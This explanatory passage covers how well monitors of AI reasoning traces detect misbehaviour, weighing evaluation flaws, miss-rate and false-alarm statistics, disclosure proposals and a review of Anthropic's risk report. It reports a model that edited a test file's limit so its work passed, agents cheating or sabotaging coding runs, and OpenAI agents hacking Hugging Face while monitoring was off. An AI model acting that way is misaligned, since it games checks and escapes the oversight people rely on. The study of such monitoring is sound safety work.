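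OpenAI also trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining compute. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

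Two large reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability. These results date from December 2025, before OpenAI reported a significant drop for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can't use them as evidence that a newer model is monitorable.

OpenAI has promised to report monitorability evaluation results for future reasoning models, and has added such results to the published safety documentation of four earlier ones. It also released some of the data and code so that other developers could do the same.

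### Problems with the released evaluations

Other developers have begun to use the released tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM shows its full trace, and finds that the two score about the same on the process tasks. Intervention evaluations are harder to compare across models because researchers keep only the questions where the intervention reliably changes the model's answer.

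In August 2026, researchers who had worked with the released evaluations published a critique showing how few questions pass the filter. For three DeepSeek models, an average of only 16–17% of 445 science questions and 3–5% of 500 maths problems passed. Different questions pass for different models, so two models' scores may differ because the questions did. Scoring both models only on questions that pass for both would be fairer, but it could leave fewer than 25 maths problems.

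*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out a more basic limitation in that the score is meant to detect a counterfactual property but uses observed answers. As with the excess fraction, researchers can estimate how many answers a hint caused, but not which ones.

Outcome-property evaluations avoid this problem if researchers can determine the property from the output. In the coding evaluation, a program must pass its tests under a length or running-time limit that is meant to be impossible to meet without cheating, so any run that passes all the tests is counted as cheating. The limit is a fraction of what a reference solution needs, but reference solutions are often far from optimal. One was 1,317 characters long, which gave a limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93. A monitor that did not flag this run would be right, but the evaluation would count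 it as a miss.

Stricter limits cause a different problem. When the limit was 20 characters, the same model changed it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote an ordinary solution. It said in its trace that the limit had to be a mistake. Whether this is cheating depends on what the instructions allowed.

The critics ran the model 750 times and sorted the 72 passing runs by hand. Counting only unjustified hacks as cheating, instead of every passing run, raised the geometric mean on the length tasks by about 17 percentage points. In one version of the running-time tasks, all 14 passing runs were genuine solutions, so a monitor had no cheating to detect.

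*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports the same difficulty. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released, so there were no cases to score. OpenAI had warned that better-behaved models would leave less to measure. Sensitivity is undefined when there are no cases, and a developer shouldn't report it as 100%.

The critics argue that only outcome-property evaluations show how useful traces are for catching misbehaviour, and that researchers should build more of them. This is a reasonable priority for sabotage or cheating. It suits the bank's case less well, because nobody can tell from a refusal alone whether the applicant's sex caused it. The bank has to test this by intervention, changing the applicant's sex on the form and comparing the decisions.

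### Two monitors and the rules they should beat

In the security study by Li and colleagues described earlier, the jury of three language models matched the human grade in only 42% of cases, even though it had the reference answer. The baseline matched the human grade in 53%.

The evidence that the traces reflected the model's reasoning is modest. Simple classifiers could detect from the model's activations whether a trace contained key steps, such as identifying a vulnerability, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. A better test removed the part of the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random parts changed it in 5 to 11.

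In one case, the model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of text in C, could make a program write past the end of its memory, and all three jurors accepted this. But the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the supposed flaw doesn't exist. The jurors had all the information they needed to see this, so a more faithful trace wouldn't have helped.

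However, the comparison of 42% with 53% makes the jury look less useful than it was. The grades were "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect", and the jury often gave the middle grade to analyses that were simply wrong. If the property is instead "this analysis is not fully correct", the published counts give these results:

| Model that wrote the analyses | Flawed analyses the jury flagged | Correct analyses it passed | Sensitivity + specificity |
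|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 25 of 28 | 14 of 31 | 134% |
| QwQ-32B | 18 of 19 | 22 of 35 | 158% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 16 of 22 | 22 of 36 | 134% |

Guessing would give a sum of 100%, as would the baseline of marking every analysis correct. So the jury failed at exact grading but could still help someone decide which analyses to check again. The rates won't apply to ordinary work, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a large share of cases that the monitor got wrong.

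Their second study has the opposite problem. They added a note to exam questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option, then asked a monitor whether the note had changed DeepSeek-14B's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 test cases. But the model gave the professor's answer in the 11 cases where the note had changed its answer, and the correct answer in the other 11, so a rule based only on the model's answer was also right every time.

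The test shows that the monitor could recognise these cases, but not that it needed the trace to do so. The monitor also had the correct answers, which a university monitoring a tutoring assistant often wouldn't have. A rule that flags every answer matching a professor's would also flag answers where the professor was right. To find out what the trace adds, researchers would need cases that the answer alone can't separate, as in the bank's test, where the model refused everyone.

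### No misses in 300 cases

The bank's monitor flagged all 300 refusals due to sex, but this doesn't show that it never misses one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect result less likely. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 1%.

For n cases without a miss, the upper limit p solves

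(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly p = 3/n. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 cases without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

As with the traces in the earlier example, the cases must be independent. If the bank ran 30 forms ten times each and the monitor gave the same verdict every time on a given form, the bank would have only 30 independent cases, and the limit would be 9.5%. The cases must also be new to the monitor. If the supplier adjusted the monitor's instructions until the monitor caught all 300, the perfect result doesn't show how well it would do on new cases.

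Even with a flawless design, the limit applies only to cases like those in the test. The bank's copy had an explicit instruction to refuse certain men. A model following an instruction is likely to mention it in its trace, but a model with a bias that nobody asked for may not mention the bias. Duzan and Stickland's monitor missed most of the influences that casual remarks had on everyday choices. If one in five real cases is of a kind the monitor never catches, it will miss at least 20% of real cases, however well it did on the test.

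Another 3,000 test cases with the same instruction wouldn't fix this. The bank would learn more from 50 cases in which the bias was produced differently, for example by training a copy on biased past decisions. It would also have to repeat the test after each update.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Half of the refusals in the bank's test were due to the applicant's sex. Misbehaviour in ordinary use can be much rarer, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose a company runs a coding agent a million times, and the agent sabotages its work in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A monitor catches 95% of the sabotaged runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

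| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real, so someone who checks them all will look at about 106 runs for each case of sabotage. The monitor is still useful, because checking 10,094 runs is far easier than checking a million. But the company can't conclude from an alarm that the agent did something wrong.

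The absence of an alarm is more informative. The chance that a run contains sabotage falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000 if the monitor doesn't flag it. The lower figure depends on the 95% sensitivity, which the company can measure only on sabotage it has staged or already discovered.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% instead of 1%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. A test with 300 harmless cases, like the bank's, can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

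The company could instead send every flagged run to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% of the remaining alarms are real. But independence is a strong assumption. AISI describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, and similar models can make similar mistakes, as the three jurors did with the null characters.

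Another option is to question the agent about a flagged run. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original trace and answer were still in their context. This generally made the models easier to monitor. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the answers to these questions without the traces the models wrote while answering. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. The method needs extra computation only for runs that someone wants to examine, so it suits a company with 10,094 alarms.

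The company should also check a random sample of runs that the monitor didn't flag. If it checks only alarms, it can learn how many were false, but not how much sabotage the monitor missed. At the rates in the table, it would have to check about 200,000 unflagged runs to expect to find one miss, so a small sample can reveal only a monitor that fails badly.

### Licensing statements

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning traces attach a licensing statement, which sets out the evidence for each link between the model and the monitor's verdict. The statement specifies the property, the cases, the monitor and the baseline. It also specifies what the monitor read, since a raw trace and a provider's summary of it are different evidence.

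The person making the claim labels each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, and not licensed if any needed link is unsupported. It is conditionally licensed if some needed links are assumed and none are unsupported.

The bank could use this format for the claim "Our monitor detects refusals caused by an applicant's sex". The bank's evidence about the ordinary model, which was not told to refuse men, comes from the experiments on the refused man's form.

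| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model to the trace | When sex influences a refusal, the trace reports this in at most 15% of cases | Unsupported |
| From the trace to the decision | Combining a woman's form with a trace written for the man raises refusals from 20% to 45% | Supported |
| From the trace to the monitor's verdict | The monitor flagged 300 of 300 affected refusals by the instructed copy | Supported |

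The results don't justify the claim, despite the perfect score in the last row. Listing the links separately prevents a strong result on one from hiding a weak result on another.

The format's "unsupported" label is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the evidence is inconclusive or that it points the other way. In Li and colleagues' tutoring example, the tests of the first link were inconclusive. The bank gets the same label even though it has good evidence that its traces leave the influence out. The statement should therefore include the reason for each label.

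### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can get raw traces and details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the traces
- how the model scores on a range of faithfulness tests
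- what share of harmful behaviour evades the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with traces than with actions alone

A review of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 found that none of them reported all five indicators, but each indicator was reported by at least one company. The proposal therefore asks only for disclosures that some developer has already made.

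Developers should report the fourth indicator, the share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, together with the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every run lets no harmful behaviour through. They should also report whether the monitor runs all the time. Davies and Bearman cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time.

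They leave developers free to choose how to measure each indicator, to allow for better methods and make gaming harder. But this means two companies' figures may not be comparable, a problem they also identify in current disclosures. Developers could reduce this problem by also reporting results on one fixed public test, even an imperfect one. Outsiders would still need access to the traces to check the figures.

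### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the company's models is unlikely, using separate claims of different strength. For example, it calls undetected severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but calls Anthropic's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

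Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

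Two parties can agree that the risk is low but disagree about why, and the reason determines how long the conclusion will last. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it could stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. Readers can therefore give the review more weight than Anthropic's own assessment, but less than an investigation in which outsiders tested the models and monitors directly.

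### Two letters to the refused man

The bank now has to tell the man what its monitor found. Suppose that, of the ordinary model's 60 refusals in the earlier experiment, the monitor flags exactly the 6 whose traces cited his sex, and that his own refusal isn't one of them.

By the earlier calculation, sex influenced at least 67% of all refusals. Of the 54 refusals that the monitor didn't flag, sex influenced at least 34, or 63%. So learning that the monitor didn't flag his refusal barely changes the estimate.

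A letter that goes beyond the evidence might read:

"Our monitor catches at least 99% of refusals caused by an applicant's sex. It did not flag yours, so your sex played no part in our decision."

The evidence supports this letter instead:

"Our monitor did not flag the refusal of your application. In a test where we told the model to refuse certain men, the monitor caught all 300 refusals affected by that instruction, but it misses most cases where the model does this without being told. The model refused your application in 60 of 100 runs, and the same application from a woman in 20 of 100. We estimate that your sex influenced at least two thirds of the refusals of your application, but we cannot tell whether the refusal you received was one of them."
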